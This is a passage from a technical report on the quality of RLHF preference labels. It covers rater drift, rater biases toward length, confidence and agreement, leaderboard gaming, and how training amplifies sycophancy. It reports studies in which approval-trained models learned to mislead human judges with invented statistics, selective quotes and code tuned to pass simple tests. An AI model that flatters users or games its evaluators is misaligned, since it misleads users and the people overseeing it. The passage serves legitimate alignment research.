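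How fast preference labels age is hard to measure. Wu's participants judged pairs from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and matched its labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. But Wu recruited different people and gave them a different task, and those differences, rather than the labels' age, could explain the whole gap.

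### The hypothesis that strain changes what raters reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another cause of drift, a sustained change in a rater's preferences that they call a rater state shift. A rater who spends weeks on stressful or distressing work may come to prefer different answers, perhaps warmer and more validating ones. The strain might come from the conversations the rater is comparing or from other work, such as moderating harmful content.

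Occasional bad days would add random noise to ratings, but a lasting change in one direction would bias them. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a practical one 50% of the time, and strained raters do so 70% of the time. If raters are strained during 40% of the work, the soothing answer wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would score the soothing answer 0.32 higher than the practical one. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the bias, because two strained raters agree on this pair 58% of the time, while two rested raters agree only 50% of the time.

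This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but have not measured any raters, and they point out that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. Public datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. A company that employs raters could test the hypothesis more directly by giving each rater similar pairs before and after a period of distressing work and randomizing the order of the tasks.

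### A schedule for repeats, anchors and expiry dates

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each rater's items hidden repeats, placed at least 20 items after the original and preferably in a later session. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds 500 judgments, which cost $250. For important datasets, they suggest having the same raters rejudge 20% to 30% of the items after one to two weeks.

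They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch people who answer at random but not to rank the others. Suppose a developer reviews anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices. About 6% of raters who answer by coin toss would avoid review, and about 9% of raters with a true repeat rate of 80% would be reviewed by mistake. A rater who judges only 60 pairs would see three to five repeats at the recommended rate, so the developer should pool the repeats of small contributors and report one figure for the group.

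When raters give scores, the developer has to decide how large a change counts as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items with an obvious right score, such as answers that are plainly off-topic, and setting the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average change on those items. If the average change is 6 points and the standard deviation is 5, the limit would be between 13.5 and 16 points. When raters choose between two answers instead, any change in their choice counts as inconsistent.

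None of these studies sets a schedule for detecting drift over months or retiring old labels. The table entries marked as proposals are starting points that a developer should adjust to its own results.

| When | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| During normal work | Repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items | Ghafouri and colleagues |
| After one to two weeks, for important datasets | Have the same raters rejudge 20% to 30% of items | Ghafouri and colleagues |
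| Every month | Collect five judgments on each of 200 anchor pairs | Proposal |
| After a new guideline or major model update | Rejudge the anchor pairs and 500 old labels | Proposal |
| After 6 months for labels that depend on current facts, 12 months for others | Stop using the labels unless a new sample confirms them | Proposal |

Anchor pairs are fixed items that raters judge every month without knowing they are special. Of the 200 pairs, about 50 should have an obvious winner, and the rest should be close. Since people in the kidney study almost never changed their minds on uncontroversial choices, a rater who misses several obvious pairs has probably stopped reading carefully. The close pairs are more likely to reveal a change in standards. Replacing 20 pairs each quarter would keep the set from becoming dated or familiar while leaving enough overlap for comparison.

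Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 54% of 1,000 anchor judgments in January and 61% in June. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 7-point rise is unlikely to be chance. The developer then compares raters who worked in both months with those who joined later. If the returning raters still choose the longer answer 54% of the time and the new raters, who made half the June judgments, choose it 68% of the time, the rise comes from the change in who is rating. If both groups choose it 61% of the time, the returning raters' standards have changed, and the developer should look for a cause such as a new guideline.

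A second rater will disagree with many labels even when they are new, so disagreement with old labels is evidence of change only if it has increased. To check this before discarding old labels, the developer can record how often a second rater matches the labels when they are new and repeat the check later with similar raters. If the match rate was 72% on 500 new labels and is 71% a year later, the labels fit current judgments almost as well as they did at first. If it has fallen to 64%, the drop is too large to attribute to chance, and the developer should relabel the subjects where the match rate fell most.

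## Checking whether preferred answers are better answers

Labels can pass every test described so far even when the raters preferred the worse answer, as did the raters who believed the myth about the Great Wall. To detect this, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings.

### Why careful raters miss errors

Checking an answer usually takes much longer than reading it. Even without a tight deadline, a rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule may judge them by length and tone instead of looking up the rule. Those features often correlate with quality, so this works fairly well except when a wrong answer also has them.

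A developer can check facts against sources, run code against tests, give experts more time to judge the answers, or wait to see what happened to people who followed the advice. None of these methods is perfect. Sources can confirm a date but can't show whether an explanation is clear, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If a chatbot explains how to fix a printer, the developer can ask the user a week later whether the printer works, but the user may have replaced it by then.

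### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers were told to check each answer on Google or Wikipedia and mark whether it contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
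|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowd workers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in normal answers and a tenth of those in authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages come from 60 or fewer answers per tone, so the difference between normal and authoritative answers could be due to chance. The contrast with cautious answers is less likely to be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

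More assertive answers got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores with the errors that other workers had marked. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did.

These workers were paying attention. In an earlier round, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although a recipe is just as accurate under an unrelated question. A poor first impression apparently affected their judgment of the facts. An attention check can therefore catch people who click at random, but passing one is weak evidence that a worker can spot errors.

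*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relies on this experiment for the claim that people overrate the accuracy of assertive answers, but the models tested are now very old, so the size of the effect with current models is uncertain.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined Anthropic's preference data for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. GPT‑4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

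The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthful answers were also more likely to win. An effect of six points would hardly matter in one comparison, but the bias toward users' beliefs is systematic, and training can amplify it.

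Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a paragraph that supported it and one that corrected it, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The false paragraphs were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told a model to deceive people and then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore tested whether people can resist skilled falsehoods more than whether they like ordinary flattery. The workers were also judging replies to someone else's mistake, and people who held the belief themselves might have chosen the false paragraph more often.

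The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a false paragraph above a brief human-written correction 95% of the time. A preference for detail could explain much of this result, since the corrections were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me." But the reward model still scored the false paragraph above a full explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Newer studies disagree about how much of this comes from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers altered to differ in one feature. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from earlier work that human raters systematically reward sycophancy. Agreeable answers in ordinary datasets may also be better in other ways, which would explain some of the disagreement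 between the papers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, rarely dropped an answer they had given when the user objected. Every version with further training did so at least sometimes. That training includes both imitating example answers and learning from preferences, so raters' choices are probably not the only cause.

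It is also unclear whether users would consider the behaviour measured in these studies to be flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers define sycophancy in five main ways but do not test how people perceive it.

### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, planted flaws in answers and found that those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. People also like visible structure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models' preference for structured answers differed from people's by only about 15 points, the smallest gap for any feature tested.

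A preference for longer answers can be correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two ways of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

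*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the effect of length separately from quality by using school maths problems, whose answers can be made much longer without changing whether they are correct. The researchers had a model pad correct answers to an average of 477 words, then checked whether length alone could make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, but some newer ones penalised them. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model still favours longer answers.

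*BiasReducer* (2026) uses public votes for another test. It selects pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would get every pair wrong. However, the test treats people's votes as correct, so it can't show whether the shorter answer was better.

### An experiment in training for approval

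These leanings matter more once a model learns from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. The researchers scored the choices against an answer key made by people who had no time limit, and the programs against an average of 34 tests each.

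The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with one based on evaluations by people who had no time limit. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because people in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

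Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged answers that models had written before and after training, covering 250 questions per task. They did not know which model had written each answer. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten and could run their own tests. They earned a bonus for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
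|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but a developer who looked only at approval would have considered all three training runs successful. After the models were trained on the untimed evaluations, readers did worse than chance.

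The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of right and wrong answers. People didn't try less hard, either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. In the reading task, they invented plausible statistics, quoted selectively and stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%.

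When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the damage. The experiment used only two tasks and small models, so it cannot show how large the effect is in current systems. Those systems make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

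### Public voting on LMArena

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used, later became LMArena. Visitors enter their own prompts and vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, because simple win rates would favour models that faced weak opponents.

Suppose model A wins 70% of its votes against a model that scores 1,000, and model B wins 50% against one that scores 1,200. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, A scores about 1,147 and B scores 1,200, so B ranks higher despite winning less often.

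As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the group then running the site wanted to know why GPT‑4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It introduced style control, which estimates the effect of length and formatting separately from the rest of the answer. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))

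Here sA and sB are the models' scores with the effect of style removed, d is the difference in length between the answers, and g is the effect of length on votes. Suppose A usually writes longer answers than B and wins 60% of the votes between them, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. If A wins only 50% when their answers are the same length, style control attributes the whole lead to length, and the models tie.

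The ranking changed when LMSYS applied style control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added controls for the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds. They warn that positive answers may also be better in ways the analysis does not measure. The same is true of length. If model A's answers are longer because they include a step that model B leaves out, style control takes away credit that A deserves.

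The best-known dispute about the site concerns Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, Meta had tuned a version for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, this version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

Surge also reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. If none of the votes were ties, the 48% agreement would be slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Ties could explain part of the disagreement, and Surge has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are poor.

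Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, cite the Maverick episode as a case where the model on the leaderboard might not match the public one. They analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. They estimate that testing ten versions can raise the best score by about 100 points.

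If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is expected to beat the average by 1.54 standard deviations. A gain of 100 points therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. With thousands of votes per version, chance would produce far less variation than that, so most of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions. Choosing the favourite would be reasonable if the company released that version and voters' preferences tracked quality, but both conditions are in doubt.

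Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. To test whether the data helps, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore learn to do well on Arena-style prompts, but the test didn't measure how far it would rise in the live ranking. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

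In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) said it planned improvements but disputed one claim as unsupported by evidence. It also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That would explain why large companies receive more data, but they would still have the advantage.

There is also evidence that votes reflect substance. In a draft study of LMArena, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence; the figure for coding is 71%. The report on *compar:IA* (2026), a similar site run by the French government, acknowledges that some voters may skim the answers or rely on length and tone, but argues that this calls for careful interpretation and does not invalidate the data. That seems right for a broad ranking, but a vote after a short read is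 poor evidence that a particular answer is correct.

### Running a validity check on a sample

A developer can measure these leanings in its own raters by mixing pairs in which the right answer is known into their normal work. Suppose it uses 200 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The right answer is longer in 100 pairs and shorter in the other 100. Raters choose the right answer in 88 of the pairs where it is longer and 62 of those where it is shorter.

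The 26-point gap is too large to be chance and shows that length often outweighs accuracy, even though the overall accuracy of 75% looks respectable. The developer can repeat the test by comparing confident wording with cautious wording, or prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief with prompts in which they don't.

The wrong answers should come from the models under evaluation, because errors that a person invents may be easier to spot. The answer key also needs checking. Sharma and colleagues admit that some of their 266 misconceptions may be true. One of the hardest is the claim that processed food has made human diets worse, and a rater who defends it is not necessarily wrong.

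A small sample gives an imprecise result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them equally good. On the other 57, they agreed with an automated correctness score 41 times, or 72%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%. The score also came from a language model, so some of the disagreements could be the model's mistakes. A test with 200 decisive judgments and a reliable answer key would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

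For questions without a known answer, the developer can compare quick judgments with careful ones. Suppose normal raters spend three minutes on each of 150 pairs of answers, and two experts separately spend half an hour on each pair with access to sources. The experts agree with each other on 132 pairs (88%), but the quick raters agree with the first expert on only 108 (72%). In 31 of the 42 disagreements, the quick raters choose the more confident answer. If confidence played no part, they would choose it in about 21. The experts' notes should show whether those confident answers contain errors that the quick raters missed.

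For a larger set of ordinary labels, a regression like the one Sharma and colleagues used can separate the influences:

log odds of choosing A = b1 × correctness + b2 × agreement + b3 × length

Each term compares A with B. Correctness is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Agreement with the user is scored the same way. Length is the base-2 logarithm of A's length divided by B's, so it is 1 if A is twice as long and −1 if A is half as long. Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for correctness, 0.25 for agreement and 0.4 for length. If one answer is correct, both are equally long and neither agrees with the user, raters choose the correct answer 73% of the time. If the wrong answer agrees with the user and is four times as long, the log odds of choosing the correct answer fall to 1.0 − 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.05, and raters choose it 49% of the time.

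The regression's estimates depend on which features the developer includes. If the developer leaves out correctness and longer answers tend to be correct, the regression will attribute to length choices that raters made because the answers were correct. Even with correctness included, the estimate for length may still reflect a preference for useful detail. The developer should therefore confirm any apparent preference for a feature with pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, and repeat the checks on answers from each newly trained model, because it may make different mistakes.

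### When no outside check exists

Humour, warmth and prose style have no correct answer to check a preference against. A developer who wants to know which of two tones people like is trying to measure the preference itself. The developer can still reach the wrong conclusion by asking the wrong people, asking at the wrong moment, or treating the preference as evidence of something else.

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. A developer who used these preferences to find the most human-like answer would usually pick the wrong one. The study asked both questions on the same screen, so one reply may have influenced the other, but the results differ so much that the developer should measure preference and human-likeness separately.

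The most direct evidence about tone comes from people using the model for their own purposes. A developer could randomly assign them to a warmer or plainer version, ask which they prefer after the first conversation, and ask again after two weeks. If 62% choose the warm version at first but only 48% do two weeks later, the first result measured that version's initial appeal. If the preference lasts, the developer can conclude that these users like the warmer tone, but not that it gives them better advice.

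Some effects of tone can be checked independently of users' preferences. The developer can ask the warm and plain versions the same factual questions, including some in which the user states a mistaken belief. If the warm version corrects 70% of the mistakes and the plain version corrects 85%, users' preference for warmth is not enough to decide which version is better.

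## What errors in the labels do to the trained model

When a developer is deciding whether to train on labels that contain mistakes, the pattern of the mistakes usually matters more than how often they occur. A model can learn the right preference from labels that are wrong a fifth of the time, but a slight bias shared by all the raters can become a strong bias in the model.

### Random flips and shared bias

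Suppose raters record each choice the wrong way round with probability e, whatever the answers are like. If P is the share of raters who truly prefer answer A, then:

recorded share for A = e + (1 − 2e) × P

If e, the share of labels flipped at random, is 20%, a true 70% preference for output A appears in the data as 62%, and a true 95% preference appears as 77%. An even split stays even. The Bradley-Terry reward gap for the 70% preference shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still gets the higher reward, as it would for any e below 50%.

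Random errors in the labels increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. Detecting a 70% preference with 80% power takes 49 judgments. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, that preference shows up as 62%, and detecting it takes 136. Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the number needed by 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 20% and 25 when e is 40%.

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that the raters share, as the Great Wall example showed. If raters who don't check the facts choose an answer that agrees with the user's false belief over an accurate one 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score agreement above accuracy.

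Many real mistakes fall between these two cases. For example, raters might compare a confident answer with a cautious one, where the confident answer is right in half the pairs and the cautious answer is right in the other half. If they choose the confident answer 95% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, they pick the right answer in 77.5% of all pairs, and in most pairs of each kind. But the confident answer wins 67.5% of the comparisons, so a reward model that can't tell which answers are correct will learn to reward confidence.

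### Experiments that add noise

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, deliberately corrupted labels to see how much label error a reward model could tolerate. They used HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has labels on seven levels from −3 to 3. They replaced some labels with levels drawn at random and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They then used two benchmarks to measure how often the model gave the better of two answers the higher score.

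| Share of labels replaced | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

If the original labels all expressed a preference, replacing half of them with random levels reverses only about 21% of all the labels and turns another 7% into ties. This is because a random level points the wrong way three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. The reversal rate is close to the 20% flip rate in the example above, and the model still learned most of what it had learned from the original labels.

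In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.8% when they moved 75% of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them. Extra noise should not improve accuracy, so differences of about 4 points are probably due to chance, and the drop at 25% in the table may be too.

The paper calls this second kind of noise systematic and concludes that its method absorbs systematic biases. The experiment can't support that conclusion for the biases that matter here, because nothing in it favoured longer, more confident or more agreeable answers. The labels moved up and down equally often, and a move of one level never reverses a preference, because −1 can become 0 or −2 but not 1.

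Errors that repeat do more harm, as an experiment with answer keys shows. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a program to check its answers against a key. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Once they had removed those, training with a tenth of the keys wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and training with all of them wrong lowered it by 9.8%.

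Another team had found that a model still improved when up to 40% of its rewards were flipped at random. The difference makes sense because independent errors partly cancel over many attempts at the same problem, while a wrong key rejects the right answer every time. The wrong keys were also mistakes that the same model had made before training, so training often rewarded errors it already tended to make.

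Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples in which people had turned questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These figures don't transfer directly to preference labels, because the queries are answer keys, not judgments about which output is better. But a rater bias that recurs on every pair of a certain kind resembles a wrong answer key more than a label flipped at random.

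### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Researchers have to estimate how many labels in a real dataset are wrong, because the dataset doesn't come with a list of its mistakes. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
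|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for Anthropic's data can't be a rate of random flips. If 39% of the labels were flipped at random, no model could predict more than 61% of them. But the regression by Sharma and colleagues predicted 71.3% of held-out choices in a sample of Anthropic's preference data.

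The figure may be so high because the program probably judged each answer separately. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, twice the roughly 161,000 pairs in the training set. A preference label shows only how an answer compared with one other answer, so a decent answer that lost to an excellent one would look mislabelled even though the rater made no mistake.

Low estimates can mislead too. If raters nearly always choose the longer answer, a model trained on their labels will predict that choice, and the program will flag the exceptions, which may come from the few raters who checked the facts. A low estimate therefore shows that the labels are predictable, but they may still be wrong. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treated the three datasets with low estimates as close to the truth in their experiments.

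Error rates worked out from agreement between raters, as described earlier, also miss the mistakes that raters share.

### How a small bias grows in training

Raters' bias towards agreeable answers, described in the previous section, is fairly small, but some models flatter people a great deal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how the raters' bias can lead to this flattery. The reward model learns the bias, and then training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward.

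The first step depends on pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward 0.405 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. When the split varies from pair to pair, agreeing answers get the higher average reward if the average of these logarithms is positive.

Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. A developer predicting the reward gap should look at how lopsided the results are as well as the overall win rate.

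Raters may prefer whichever answer supports the view in the prompt, so a dataset that covers both sides of a debate equally can still teach a model to agree with the user.

For the second step, Shapira and colleagues use the solution to the optimisation problem in RLHF, the same one that underlies direct preference optimisation:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

Here k is the optimisation pressure, or 1/β in the earlier notation. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all corrections have a reward 0.405 lower, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(k × 0.405), which is 1.5 to the power of k. A model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before training has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At k = 5, the odds become 0.43 × 7.6, or 3.25, and the model agrees about 76% of the time.

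| Pressure (k) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time, so at a pressure of 5 the model is more one-sided than they were.

Unlike a mild shared bias, which trains the model in the wrong direction, heavy random noise only makes training less effective. Suppose the raters prefer the correction by 70 to 30 but flip 20% of their labels at random, so that the data shows 62 to 38. At a pressure of 5, the same model's agreement with false beliefs falls from 30% to about 4%, compared with 0.6% without the flips.

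The general rule is a covariance condition:

change in share = Cov(agrees, exp(k × reward)) / average of exp(k × reward)

"Agrees" is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and the covariance and the average are taken over the answers the model gave before training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that exp(k × reward) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. In the example, it is 7.59 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59, or 1.38, and the average is 2.98. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.46, the rise in agreement from 30% to 76%.

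The same calculation applies to any other trait, such as length or a confident tone. The result also depends on the starting model. If the model agreed with false beliefs only 1% of the time before training, a pressure of 5 would raise that sevenfold, to about 7%, but the model would still correct the user in the other 93% of its answers.

At low pressure, the average rewards of the two kinds of answer are enough to predict which kind will become more common. At high pressure, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine the direction. Suppose agreeing answers have a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the best 5% have a reward of 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at a pressure of 1, but falls below 0.1% at a pressure of 5, because training concentrates on the best corrections. If the extreme rewards go to agreeing answers instead, agreement can fall at low pressure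 and rise at high pressure. A developer who tests a model after light training therefore can't assume that further training will move it in the same direction.

Selecting answers by reward score can also increase agreement with the user, even without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, and the model agrees 30% of the time, the chosen answer will agree with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% when N is 4. In practice the scores overlap, so the effect is usually weaker.

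### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for this pattern in three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts came from factual question sets and included a user's mistaken answer. One prompt asked whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

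The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for the small and large reward models.

Next, the researchers had a different language model answer the same prompts and applied best-of-N selection to its answers. Larger values of N produced more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less on the others. After RLHF training, the language model also agreed with mistakes more often than before.

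These experiments support the second step better than the first. They measured the reward models' scores but not the choices of the raters behind them, so they don't show how much of the tilt came from the raters. The design of the selection test also partly guarantees its result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then picked the answers. The two sets of answers may have differed in style as well as in agreement, since Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or warmth. They acknowledge that an encouraging tone could explain some of the gap.

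The theory also assumes that the reward model learned from unlimited data and that training found the exact optimum. Neither is true in practice, so the 76% in the example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what a particular model will do.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that supports it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, developers would need to treat users' thumbs-up ratings more carefully than labels from people who didn't write the prompts, and the withdrawn GPT‑4o update would be consistent with their explanation.

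### Reward over-optimisation

Even unbiased raters don't produce a perfect reward model. Reward over-optimisation occurs when more training or selection keeps raising the reward but makes the answers worse. The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given by the large model rose at first and then fell.

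For best-of-N selection, they found that a simple curve fitted the large model's scores:

score = d × (a − b × d), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.3, the score peaks when the developer picks the best of about 43 answers. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a score about a fifth lower, although the small reward model rates those answers higher.

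Part of the explanation is that choosing the answer with the highest reward tends to pick one whose reward is too high. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. On average, half of the top answer's lead over the average answer will then be error. Although random label noise still leaves the better answer preferred on average, it makes this problem worse when labels are scarce, because the reward model has less to learn from.

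The models in that study are old, and current developers use larger reward models, so the exact curves may no longer apply. The basic problem remains, but a developer can catch this version of it by asking people to judge the trained model's answers, because their ratings will have fallen even though the reward rose.

Ratings would not reveal a bias that the raters share. If the raters favour agreement, they will probably like the over-trained model more. Similarly, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training raised people's approval while accuracy barely changed.

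### Correcting for random flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can adjust the training loss to cancel its effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimisation:

robust loss = ((1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed)) / (1 − 2e)

L(recorded) is the ordinary loss for the choice in the data, and L(reversed) is what the loss would be if the rater had chosen the other answer. When e is zero, this is the ordinary loss.

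In the Euro 2024 example, a reward gap of 2 in favour of Spain gave a loss of 0.13 for a rater who chose Spain and 2.13 for one who chose England. With e at 20%, the robust losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If the true choice is Spain, the label will be Spain 80% of the time and England 20%. The average robust loss is then 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, the same as the original loss with the correct label.

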